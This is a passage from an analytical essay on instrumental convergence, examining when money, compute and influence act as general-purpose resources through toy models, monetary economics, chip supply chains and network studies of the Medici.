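Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on a forum, and Jeremy Gillen objected that none of its models contains an action comparable to gaining resources. Gillen proposed a model that does, in which the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent has a million steps to edit them. The agent can also spend steps on better technology or on resources that make later edits larger.

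Gallow was unsure whether random agents would favour gathering there. More plans begin with gathering, which would bias agents towards it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which would bias agents against it.

Gillen then made the example more precise. One plan consists of a million small edits. Another begins with "improve technology" and continues with 999,999 edits ten times as large. Gillen accepted that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan, but this doesn't determine how the agent's best plan begins. Almost every agent's best plan could still start with better technology. Gillen also stipulated that nothing happens by chance and that the upgrade doesn't change the number of actions available, so neither of Gallow's two competing biases would apply.

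Gillen is right that comparing plans in pairs cannot settle what an agent does first. Gillen also remarked that whether the best plan starts with the upgrade depends "a little" on how desires are distributed, but in a small version of the example it depends almost entirely on that distribution.

Suppose an agent starts at 0 on a number line and has four moves, each of which takes it one place left or right or leaves it where it is. Before setting off, it can give up one move for an upgrade that makes every later step three places long. Only its final position matters. It can reach nine places without the upgrade (−4 to 4) and seven with it (0, ±3, ±6 and ±9).

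If each place has its own independent reward, the upgrade is probably not worth taking. Of the 13 places within reach, four can be reached only with the upgrade, six only without it, and three either way.

Now suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to some target between −20 and 20. Nearby places then have similar values, and range matters more than precision. The upgrade is better for 30 of the 41 whole-number targets and worse for six.

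Other commenters on the draft objected to the assumption that desires are independent, because similar worlds usually have similar value. Theirs is the stronger argument for goals like people's, since someone who wants a warm house doesn't assign an unrelated value to every possible temperature.

Upgrading is the better choice under either assumption if the upgrade instead lets the agent take steps of any length up to three places. The agent can then reach every place from −9 to 9, including all those it could reach before, so upgrading never leaves it worse off, whatever its goal. It can reach ten of those 19 places only by upgrading. Gillen's upgrade replaces short steps with long ones, so it removes options as well as adding them.

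### A checklist for general-purpose resources

These results suggest four conditions for calling something a general-purpose resource.

| Condition | Where the models rely on it | What fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It adds options without removing any. | Benson-Tilsen and Soares's pool; Tarsney's inclusion | Savings that disqualify their owner from a grant |
| It converts into many ends. | Tarsney's interiority | A voucher for flights to Cairo |
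| It keeps until the agent needs it. | Benson-Tilsen and Soares's pool | A lorryload of ripe peaches |
| It costs less to get than it returns. | Benson-Tilsen and Soares's cheap lunches | A fortune that takes a lifetime to make |

The first three conditions concern what a resource does for an agent that already has it. Only the fourth concerns whether an agent will try to acquire it, and the answer can differ between agents. The drawbacks of acquiring a resource include the time it takes, the risk of failure and anything the agent dislikes about the means, so earning a monthly salary can meet the fourth condition even when robbing a bank does not.

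Whether a resource passes the four tests can also depend on the amount. If a traveller can earn a coin in an afternoon, the first coin may well pass all four, because it lets the traveller reach three cities. A second coin adds no more cities, so it isn't worth another afternoon.

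## Money as a hub between goods

The traveller's coin buys only flights, whereas ordinary money buys almost anything on sale. We can explain this with a different map, in which each point is a good and two goods are linked if people can swap one for the other in a market.

### One hundred goods

If each of 100 goods trades directly against every other, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 markets. If one good serves as money and the rest trade only against it, there are 99, a fiftieth as many. Someone with apples who wants shoes then needs two trades instead of one.

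The second network is a star with money at its centre. The other goods form 4,851 pairs, and the shortest path between each pair runs through money, so money has a betweenness of 1. Deleting it ends all trade. In the first network, every good has a betweenness of 0, and deleting one leaves the other 99 as tradable as before.

Money is also a hub. Its owner can get any of 99 goods in one trade, while the owner of apples must first sell them for money, so getting any other good takes two trades. If selling were free and instant, Turner and colleagues' limit on how much POWER can differ between neighbouring states would apply, and a patient agent would have almost the same POWER with apples as with their value in money. This star-shaped network of trades makes money a bottleneck, but money is much better to hold than apples only if selling is harder than buying.

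A second money, like a second hub airport, makes the first less critical. If two goods both trade against everything else, there are 197 markets. Each of the two can still be exchanged directly for the other 99 goods, but its betweenness falls from 1 to 0.49, and trade can continue through the other if either disappears.

### How a good becomes money

*On the Origins of Money* (Menger, 1892) starts from the fact that selling is harder than buying. Someone who buys a coat and tries to resell it in the same market will get less than they paid, and the size of this loss varies between goods. A corn dealer at an organised market can sell almost any quantity at once for a few pence below the current price, but the owner of Sanskrit manuscripts may have to wait a long time or accept very little. Menger called a good more *saleable* the more easily its owner can sell it, at any convenient time,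 near the going price. Saleability depends on how many people want the good and can pay for it, how scarce and divisible it is, and how easily it can be transported and preserved.

Now suppose the owner of the manuscripts wants a cow. Few cow owners want manuscripts, but more will take silver, so the owner does better to sell the manuscripts to a scholar for silver, even without any other use for it. A few traders notice this first, and others copy them when they succeed. As more people accept silver in order to pass it on, it becomes even more saleable relative to other goods. Menger thought that the precious metals became money in this way and that the state only perfected them later, for example by minting coins.

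Once a good has become money, it is a hub because its owner can buy anything on the market straight away, usually at the normal price. By contrast, an owner of surgical instruments whose creditors are pressing for payment must first find a buyer, at a price that depends largely on chance.

Later models describe other ways for trade to concentrate. *Thick Market Externality and Concentration of 'Money'* (Starr and Spini, 2022) assumes that trading costs less in busy markets, which attracts more trade to them and can leave only a few monies. *A Walrasian Theory of Money and Barter* (Banerjee and Maskin, 1996) assumes that people cannot judge the quality of goods they neither make nor consume. The good whose better and worse versions differ least then "mediates every trade", as the centre of the star does.

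The origin of money is disputed. *The Implausibility of the Barter Narrative & Credit Money in Ancient Babylon*, an article in a student journal, argues that no past economy ran mainly on barter and that Babylonians made wide use of loan contracts. If so, Menger may be wrong to start from barter. But an agent entering a market today still finds sellers who want money and won't accept goods such as manuscripts instead.

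### Accepting a good you will not use

Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, built a model in which people decide for themselves what to accept. Kehoe, Kiyotaki and Wright (1993), in *More on money as a medium of exchange*, restate and extend it. The model has three goods and three equally common types of people:

- Type 1 consumes good 1 and makes good 2.
- Type 2 consumes good 2 and makes good 3.
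- Type 3 consumes good 3 and makes good 1.

If two people of different types meet, each with the good they made, only one of them wants the other's good. Barter for immediate use is therefore impossible until somebody accepts a good they will not consume.

In each period, everyone meets one other person at random, and the two swap goods if both agree. People can store one good at a time, at a storage cost that is lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3. Anyone who gets the good they want consumes it at once and makes a new unit of the good they produce.

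Type 2 should always swap good 3 for good 1, because good 1 is cheaper to store and type 1 will trade good 2 for it. Type 3 should never swap good 1 for good 2, because good 2 costs more to store and type 2 already accepts good 1.

Type 1 has a harder choice, because good 3 costs more to store than good 2 but may be easier to trade. Type 3 always has good 1 and will always swap it for good 3. With good 2, type 1 can get good 1 only from a type 2 agent who already has some.

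Suppose getting good 1 next period is worth 30 to type 1 today. The chance of meeting type 3 is 1/3, so holding good 3 gives an expected gain of 10. If no type 1 accepts good 3, half of type 2s hold good 1, so holding good 2 gives an expected gain of 5. It is then worth it for type 1 to accept good 3 if storing it costs less than 5 more than storing good 2.

If every type 1 accepts good 3, fewer of them have good 2 to offer, so type 2s take longer to get rid of good 1, and about 59% of them hold it. Good 2 then becomes more useful to type 1, and the advantage of good 3 falls to about 4.1.

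All type 1s accept good 3 if the extra storage cost is below 4.1, and none do if it is above 5. In between, Kehoe and colleagues find an equilibrium in which only some type 1s accept good 3 and nobody gains by changing what they accept. At an extra cost of 4.5, about half accept it.

When type 1 refuses good 3, people trade good 1 for good 2 or good 3, but never good 2 for good 3. Good 1 is then the only money and the centre of a star-shaped network. When type 1 accepts good 3, all three pairs of goods trade directly. Goods 1 and 3 are then both money, because some people accept each of them only to pass it on, and neither is a bottleneck. A slightly lower storage cost for good 3 can cause this change even if nothing about good 1 changes.

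### Money that depends on belief

Acceptance matters most for fiat money, which is useless except for exchange. Kiyotaki and Wright found equilibria in which fiat money circulates as the general medium of exchange, and concluded that what becomes money depends on people's beliefs as well as the properties of the goods.

Whether a token is worth accepting depends on how many sellers accept it, not on the token itself. Suppose there are a hundred goods, and each person makes one and wants another. Two people who meet at random can barter about once in 10,000 meetings, whereas someone with a token meets a person who has the right good about once in 100. If everyone accepts tokens, a token is much better to hold than a good. If fewer than one seller in a hundred accepts them, barter is quicker and people are right to refuse tokens.

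*Is Money Essential?*, by Jiang, Norman and colleagues, reports a matching pattern in laboratory experiments. Fiat money significantly raised output and welfare when the model had an equilibrium in which people use it, but not otherwise.

*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises models in this tradition for treating money as only a medium of exchange that avoids the difficulties of barter, and argues that fiat money does not fit them well. These models also lack a state. In *Why Is There Money?* (Starr 2001), fiat money has a positive value because the government accepts it for taxes. Since the tax office takes the token whatever other people believe, people have a reason to accept it from each other too.

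People may also refuse a good that would serve them well as money. In *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Ochs and Duffy (1999) had people trade in a version of the three-good model. They strongly tended to prefer goods that were cheaper to store, even when accepting a costlier one would have earned them more, and they based their choices mainly on their own past payoffs.

*Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) describes similar failures in computer simulations. In one simulation, 150 artificial agents had not learned to accept good 3 after 1,000 periods, although accepting it was the best choice for type 1. In another, with a smaller gap in storage costs and some agents able to imitate successful strategies, the agents reached the predicted equilibrium in up to 89% of runs. An optimal agent accepts good 3 because of what it can get later, but an agent that learns by trial and error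 experiences the higher storage cost first.

### Money inside a state

On the network of goods, money is a single point. In a model of one agent, it is a number inside the state, along with the agent's location and possessions. Together with prices, this number determines the agent's *budget set*, which contains every combination of goods the agent can afford:

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ m

Here m is the agent's money, each p is the price of a good, and each x is the quantity bought. Suppose apples cost 1 and books cost 4. With 4 coins, an agent can afford six combinations: one book, or zero to four apples. With 8 coins, it can afford 15, including all of those six, which is Tarsney's inclusion. The extra coins don't help an agent who wants only one book.

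The same owner can choose any of the 15 combinations, which is not true of the exits from the false hub "owns a million". But the larger budget contains the smaller one only if prices are the same for both. If everyone's money doubles and all prices double too, no budget set changes. So what an agent can do with a sum of money depends partly on how much everyone else has.

### Why an agent might wait to spend

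A budget set describes what an agent could buy now. Money is also useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what to buy. Suppose a traveller with 100 will learn tomorrow whether a job is in Oslo or Cairo, which are equally likely. A non-refundable ticket to either city costs 100. The right ticket is worth 160 to the traveller and the wrong one 40.

A ticket bought today is worth 100 on average, while a traveller who waits will get the one worth 160. Waiting is therefore worth 60, minus any loss from the delay. If the traveller expects only a rumour that is right three times in four, waiting yields 130 on average, so it is worth 30. If no news will come, waiting is worth nothing. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) similarly explain why people hold liquid assets, which can be exchanged quickly at little loss, by arguing that the value of flexibility depends on how much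 information people expect to receive.

A ticket can be fairly liquid too. If the traveller can resell it for 80 and add 20 to buy the right one, buying today yields 150 on average, nearly as much as waiting.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. The traveller, for example, values having both tickets available at 160 and either one alone at 100. Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, such a person chooses as if unsure of their own future tastes. The value of a set A is then

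U(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s),

where s runs over the possible future tastes and the maximum is over the items x in A.

Like Kreps's formula, POWER combines the value of the best available option across many possible goals. But the average in POWER can represent an observer's uncertainty about what the agent wants, while Kreps's sum represents the agent's own uncertainty about what it will want. A traveller who already knows that the job is in Oslo should buy the ticket, even if an observer doesn't know where the traveller is going. Similarly, an observer's uncertainty about an AI system's goal doesn't give the system a reason to keep its money unspent.

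Businesses face the traveller's problem when they buy machinery. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should make an investment it cannot undo only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The option to resell may help less than the ticket example suggests. The calculations in *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) indicate that even a small gap between the purchase and resale prices of capital brings a firm's costs closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under resale at the full purchase price.

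In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) let subjects choose between menus of work contracts before deciding how hard to work. They found that 48% strictly preferred to keep more options open.

### Where the fit fails

Money stops being a strict bottleneck before it stops being a hub, because people can get some goods without it. A farmer can eat home-grown apples or swap them with a neighbour for eggs. If people start to trade one pair of goods in the star directly, money loses only one of its 4,851 pairs, but it is no longer a strict bottleneck for anyone who wants to swap those two goods.

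Money remains a hub in most other cases where trade departs from the star, but it leads to fewer goods. If nine of the 99 other goods are not for sale, money can still buy the remaining 90, though it doesn't help someone who wants only something that isn't for sale, such as a friend's forgiveness. Menger claimed only that money gives its owner control over goods on the market, and he counted political and social restrictions among the limits on trade.

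The hub also shrinks when prices rise as one buyer buys more. Suppose the first unit of a good costs 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. Ten coins buy four units and twenty buy only five. The larger sum still buys everything the smaller one does, but the extra ten coins add much less than they would at a fixed price. Even a very rich buyer may be unable to buy the last units at any price.

Spending money reduces the range of goods an agent can reach from the hub. Someone with 8 coins who buys a book for 4 has 4 left, and can no longer buy the eight apples that 8 coins would have bought. If the book resells for 3, selling it brings the total back to 7. Making money harder to earn doesn't reduce what people can buy with the money they already have, but it makes the hub less worth reaching for those who don't have money yet.

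Restrictions on the funds can remove the hub, as with the ten single-purpose trusts. A frozen account has no exits until the freeze ends. If that takes 30 days and the agent discounts at γ = 0.99 per day, the options the money will provide are worth about 74% of what they would be worth today. At γ = 0.9 they are worth about 4%, so a temporary freeze can be almost as bad as a permanent one for an impatient agent.

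When people stop accepting a currency, another good replaces it as the hub. In Banerjee and Maskin's model, high inflation drives traders away from fiat money and back to a commodity. Someone whose savings are all in the old currency then owns something that few people want. The loss of acceptance can also be partial. *Money, inflation tax, and trading behavior* (Babutsidze, Bonetto and colleagues, 2025) finds equilibria with partial as well as full acceptance of money.

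An agent may lack the legal capacity to own money or make contracts. Money may then not be a hub for that agent, even if it is one for everyone else. The agent may still be able to direct someone else's spending. For example, a software agent with a company's payment card can buy whatever the card allows. But it loses those options if the company cancels the card, so the company's permission is a bottleneck for everything the agent buys with the card.

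## Compute as a resource for agents that must pay to think

In Omohundro's example, the chess robot wants more computers so that it can search further ahead. But an optimal policy already assigns the best move to every position, so more computing power can't improve it. A story by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, which Turner and colleagues cite, raises the same puzzle. Minsky imagined that an agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computers. If the agent's actions are keystrokes and it earns a reward for a correct proof, however, the optimal policy is to type one out.

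The main theorems therefore give an agent no reason to want compute for thinking. An optimal agent can use compute only for its effects on the outside world, for example by renting chips to customers or trading them for steel. A model can explain why the chess robot wants a deeper search only if the agent in it doesn't yet know the best move.

### POWER for imperfect agents

Turner and colleagues describe such an agent in an appendix. They start from an odd verdict of their own measure. One available policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, yet we wouldn't say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. So they replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. The imperfect agent's POWER is then

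POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′, γ)],

where s′ is the state that follows s, V_pol is the total discounted reward the agent collects from there, and E is again the average over reward functions. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The example is a map in which half of the actions at the start lead to a left branch and half to a right branch. The left branch has two final places, and half of the actions there lead to each. The right branch has three, but two of them are almost impossible to find because only one of the agent's 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions leads to each. All the others lead to the third.

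Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is far-sighted. At first it knows nothing and acts at random, so its POWER is 1/2. After some exploration, it can reach both places on the left and the easy one on the right, so it picks the best of three and its POWER rises to 3/4. Once it knows the whole map, it picks the best of five, and its POWER is 5/6.

The better branch also changes. An agent that knows the whole map has POWER 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left, so the right branch is the better hub for it. An agent that can't find the hidden places has only 1/2 on the right, so it gains more POWER by going left.

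More compute helps this agent once it has a description of the map and has to work out how to use it. If the agent can find the hidden places only by trying actions one at a time, no physically possible computer could try enough of them.

### Better choices and more choices

Money raises POWER by giving an agent more options, and compute raises it by helping the agent choose among them. Suppose a traveller can afford a flight to only one city. The average reward is 1/2, however hard the traveller thinks. Now suppose the traveller can afford a flight to any one of three cities. The average is still 1/2 if the traveller can't tell them apart, but it rises to 3/4 if the traveller can work out which is best. In this example, extra money and extra thought raise the average only when combined.

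A better policy also improves an agent's prospects in many states. On Turner and colleagues' map, an agent that goes from knowing nothing to knowing everything gains POWER at all three states where it has a choice, but none at the five final states, where it has nothing left to decide. An agent can use better planning in any situation that still leaves it a decision, whereas a train fare helps only someone who can get to a station.

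### What a computation is worth

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of when an agent should stop thinking and act. They valued a computation by how much it improves the agent's choice on average, minus the loss from the delay, so a computation that cannot change what the agent does has no value.

For example, suppose a traveller has an unlimited list of possible destinations, with independent rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1. The traveller must evaluate a destination before choosing it, and each evaluation costs c. If the best destination so far is worth x, the expected gain from evaluating one more is

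∫ₓ¹ (v − x) dv = (1 − x)²/2.

The traveller should continue as long as this exceeds c. If c is 0.02, the traveller should stop at the first destination worth at least 0.8. On average, the traveller evaluates five destinations at a total cost of 0.1 and finds one worth 0.9, for a net result of 0.8.

If a faster computer cuts the cost of an evaluation to a quarter, the traveller accepts only destinations worth at least 0.9, evaluates ten on average and nets 0.9. Cutting the cost to a quarter again raises the net result to 0.95. Each fourfold improvement in compute halves the shortfall from 1, so the first improvement adds twice as much as the second. Gallow's milk-delivering agent may gain nothing even from the first improvement if it already knows the way to the shop.

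A modeller can fit all this into an ordinary MDP by recording what the agent has worked out in the state and treating each computation as an action. An agent following the optimal policy in this larger MDP makes the best choice of what to compute, but doesn't know the results in advance. Extra chips now give the agent more options, just as money does, because they let it finish more computations before a deadline. Whether compute improves the policy or adds options therefore depends on how the modeller groups situations into states. The rewards should not depend on this record of what the agent has worked out, or the larger MDP will have the same problem as the student's unread blog.

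Experiments with language models also show gains from extra compute at inference, when the model is being used. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let an open model attempt software repair tasks many times. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the software tests. One attempt solved 15.9% of the tasks, and 250 attempts solved 56%. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have solved 82%, so extra attempts must have done little for some tasks. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a good attempt, and many goals have no equivalent of software tests.

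More recent systems reason at length before they answer. 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on data released by Anthropic, that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. On Anthropic's index of general capabilities, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 142.5. But OpenAI also gave o1 extra training in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that training from that of longer thinking.

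### Compute as a bottleneck for developers

Before an agent can use compute to think, a developer has to use far more to build it. In 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, described a supply chain for advanced chips that depended on very few companies at several stages. Nvidia designed most of the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone made the lithography machines for the most advanced processes.

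Only ASML was a bottleneck in the strict sense, and only for those processes. Nvidia was more like a hub, heavily used but possible to bypass, since Google, for example, designed its own AI chips. A government that wants to limit another country's access to compute can use any of these positions, but the effect depends on what alternatives that country has.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Companies in China have worked around the limits mainly by renting chips abroad, using Chinese chips, and using the chips they have more efficiently.

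### Rented access

Export controls originally applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company could rent computing time on a chip in another country. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes a market with no customer caps, in which providers don't publish how much compute Chinese companies use. This makes it hard to tell how far the earlier controls reduced China's access to compute.

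A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for export controls, said in a press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100s, which launched in 2022 and are rated at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that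 already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

Under the rule, companies can still rent compute below the threshold, and the US government can grant licences for more. Above the threshold, the government's permission is a bottleneck for rented access to the chips the rule covers.

### Chinese chips

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from sales data which chips were inside. They found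 only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the Horinger estimate, expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a total output of computing power roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

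The calculation also shows why removing one bottleneck may not help much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's usable supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would do less with the memory. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave its output below half of Nvidia's.

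A single company can obtain more compute than these national totals suggest. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes plans by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, for a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips. Chinese chips can also train models, though according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, they are likely to cost developers more and come with less reliable software.

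But chips sold to DeepSeek are unavailable to other buyers. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Chinese chips may therefore be a workable substitute in DeepSeek's case but a poor one for China as a whole.

### Better algorithms

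A developer can also reduce the compute it needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress with a curve that plots a model's capability against its training compute. A better training method shifts the curve to the left, so the same capability takes less compute.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave evidence that this shift has been large. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that figure.

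The figure matters because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer using the newer methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors.

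Better algorithms are a good substitute for compute if the goal is to reach a fixed level of capability. They help less with catching up to a competitor that has more chips, because the competitor can use the same methods and get more from them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design it replaced grows with model size. A developer with few chips therefore gains less from the transformer than a developer with many.

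Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on the starting point. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. One reader objected that the estimate relies on models whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A later developer can match such a model with far less compute without improving much on the best methods of the time.

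Finding better algorithms takes compute too. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The bottleneck may therefore have moved from the final training run to the research before it.

China's record suggests that a shortage of compute delays AI developers more than it excludes them. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, even though the United States had far more compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with openly available weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. That is a short delay for such a large difference in chip production.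 But Chinese developers could also rent foreign chips during this period, so we can't attribute the short delay to better algorithms alone.

### One stock of chips, many uses

Within an AI company, compute is more like money because the same chips can serve different purposes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research, and customer services. Moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive, while moving it from capability research delays them. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to early safety research lowers the chance to 51%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

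Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using this flexibility to slow AI development. In their illustration, a company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research cuts that share to 19% and gives more to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They treat research compute as an imperfect bottleneck, since a company with less of it would still reach the explosion later.

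Buying more chips may also become harder for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they can currently increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production does.

### Compute for a running agent

A trained agent needs some compute to run at all, so compute as a whole is a strict bottleneck for everything it does. But it can run on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, and many different data centres might be able to host it. An export rule that sets back the company that built the agent could therefore leave the agent itself unaffected.

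Compute beyond that minimum is a hub for the agent because it helps with many goals. The agent can use it to search longer, check its work or run copies of itself in parallel. It also has substitutes for the extra compute, such as asking an expert or using a calculator. If it has no deadline, it can take longer instead. An agent with half the chips may reach the same answer in twice the time, a delay that matters little to a patient agent.

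Compute also fails one of the tests for a general-purpose resource, because unused computing time can't be saved for later. Chips last for years, but Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a cluster that equals 1% of one quarter's sales will equal only 0.4% of quarterly sales a year later. An agent that expects to need a lot of compute next year may therefore do better to save money and rent the compute then, provided somebody is willing to rent to it.

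## Influence and institutional access as positions in a network

An agent that relies on other people's cooperation can lose it, as when a company stops renting it chips. Money also depends on other people, since it works only while sellers accept it, but most sellers treat all buyers alike. Influence, the ability to change what other people do, depends on how particular people respond to a particular agent. An adviser whom the mayor trusts can't transfer that trust to a stranger, and loses the position if the mayor stops listening.

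We can draw influence as a map whose points are people or families and whose links are relationships. A *broker* connects people who have no direct link to each other.

### The Medici as brokers

The best-known study of brokerage is about the Medici, a banking family that took control of Florence in 1434. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) used a history by Dale Kent to reconstruct the ties among 92 leading families. They recorded nine kinds of tie, including marriage, trade, bank employment and personal loans.

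The median family in the Medici party had about 21,000 florins, about the same as among the party's opponents, the oligarchs. But the Medici's supporters had few ties to each other or to the rest of the elite, and reached both mainly through the Medici. Families that married into the Medici had typically married into only two other families. The corresponding figures for two groups of leading oligarchs were 4.5 and 6.5.

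Padgett and Ansell also calculated how much each party's ties were concentrated on a few families, using a network-wide version of betweenness that equals 1 for a perfect star and 0 if all points are equally central. For marriage ties, the measure was 0.36 in the Medici party and 0.18 among the oligarchs. For economic ties, it was 0.43 and 0.20.

The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own neighbourhood. The old families despised the new ones and seldom met them, so the two halves of the Medici party had little contact except through the Medici themselves. Among the families that depended on the Medici for access to the rest of the elite, 93% joined the party.

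This structure helped the Medici in a crisis. When the oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to bring troops and seize the government, only some came. They consulted one another, and some drifted away. The Medici's supporters quickly assembled to defend the city hall, even though Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice. Padgett and Ansell argue that the oligarchs had too many families of equal rank, who all talked to one another and had a plausible claim to lead.

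Padgett and Ansell don't think Cosimo de' Medici planned to become a broker. In their account, the party formed around him, and he realised what he could do with it only later, during a war with Milan. The case is therefore better evidence that a broker's position is useful than that ambitious people seek one out.

Once he had the position, Cosimo rarely gave speeches, explained himself or committed to a goal. He kept his own options open, partly by limiting other people's. Padgett and Ansell compare this to chess, where a strong player keeps several plans open while forcing the opponent to settle on one.

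### Shortest paths and structural holes

A smaller version of the marriage data, often used in teaching, has 16 families, one of which has no ties to the others. The blog post *a foray into network analysis* (2018) calculates betweenness for this version. The table shows the results for four families, each as a share of the 91 pairs formed by the other connected families. It also shows how many pairs would lose every path between them if that family were removed.

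| Family | Betweenness | Pairs cut off without it |
|---|---|---|
| Medici | 0.52 | 35 |
| Guadagni | 0.25 | 13 |
| Albizzi | 0.21 | 13 |
| Strozzi | 0.10 | 0 |

The Medici rank first on both measures, but they are a strict bottleneck for only 35 of the 91 pairs. The other pairs could connect without them, though sometimes by a longer route.

The sociologist Ronald Burt used the term *structural hole* for a gap between two people who both have ties to a third person but not to each other. The third person, the broker, hears news from both sides and can choose what to pass on. The hole closes if the other two get to know each other.

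Burt's measure of *constraint* is low for someone with many partners who have no ties to one another:

cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σ_q pᵢ_q p_qⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of i's ties that go to j, and q runs over third parties with ties to both. If i has n partners and none of them have ties to each other, each contributes (1/n)², so constraint is 1/n. In the 16-family data, the Guadagni have four partners with no ties to each other and score 0.25. The Medici have six partners, which would give 0.17, but the Ridolfi and the Tornabuoni are also linked by marriage, which raises the score to 0.21. *Examining additional centrality measures in the Florentine network* reports that this is still the lowest score of any family. The Guadagni come close to the Medici on this measure, even though the Guadagni's betweenness is half that of the Medici.

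### When the centre of a chain is weak

A broker who passes on information can deal with everyone at once. But in a market, an agreement with one partner often rules out an agreement with another, so the most central person may do badly.

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi (1983) tested this in the laboratory. Their smallest network was a chain of five people:

outer – inner – centre – inner – outer

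Each link let two people divide 24 points if they could agree on how to split them. Each person could make only one deal per round. (Other links, worth only 8 points, also existed, but they matter little here.)

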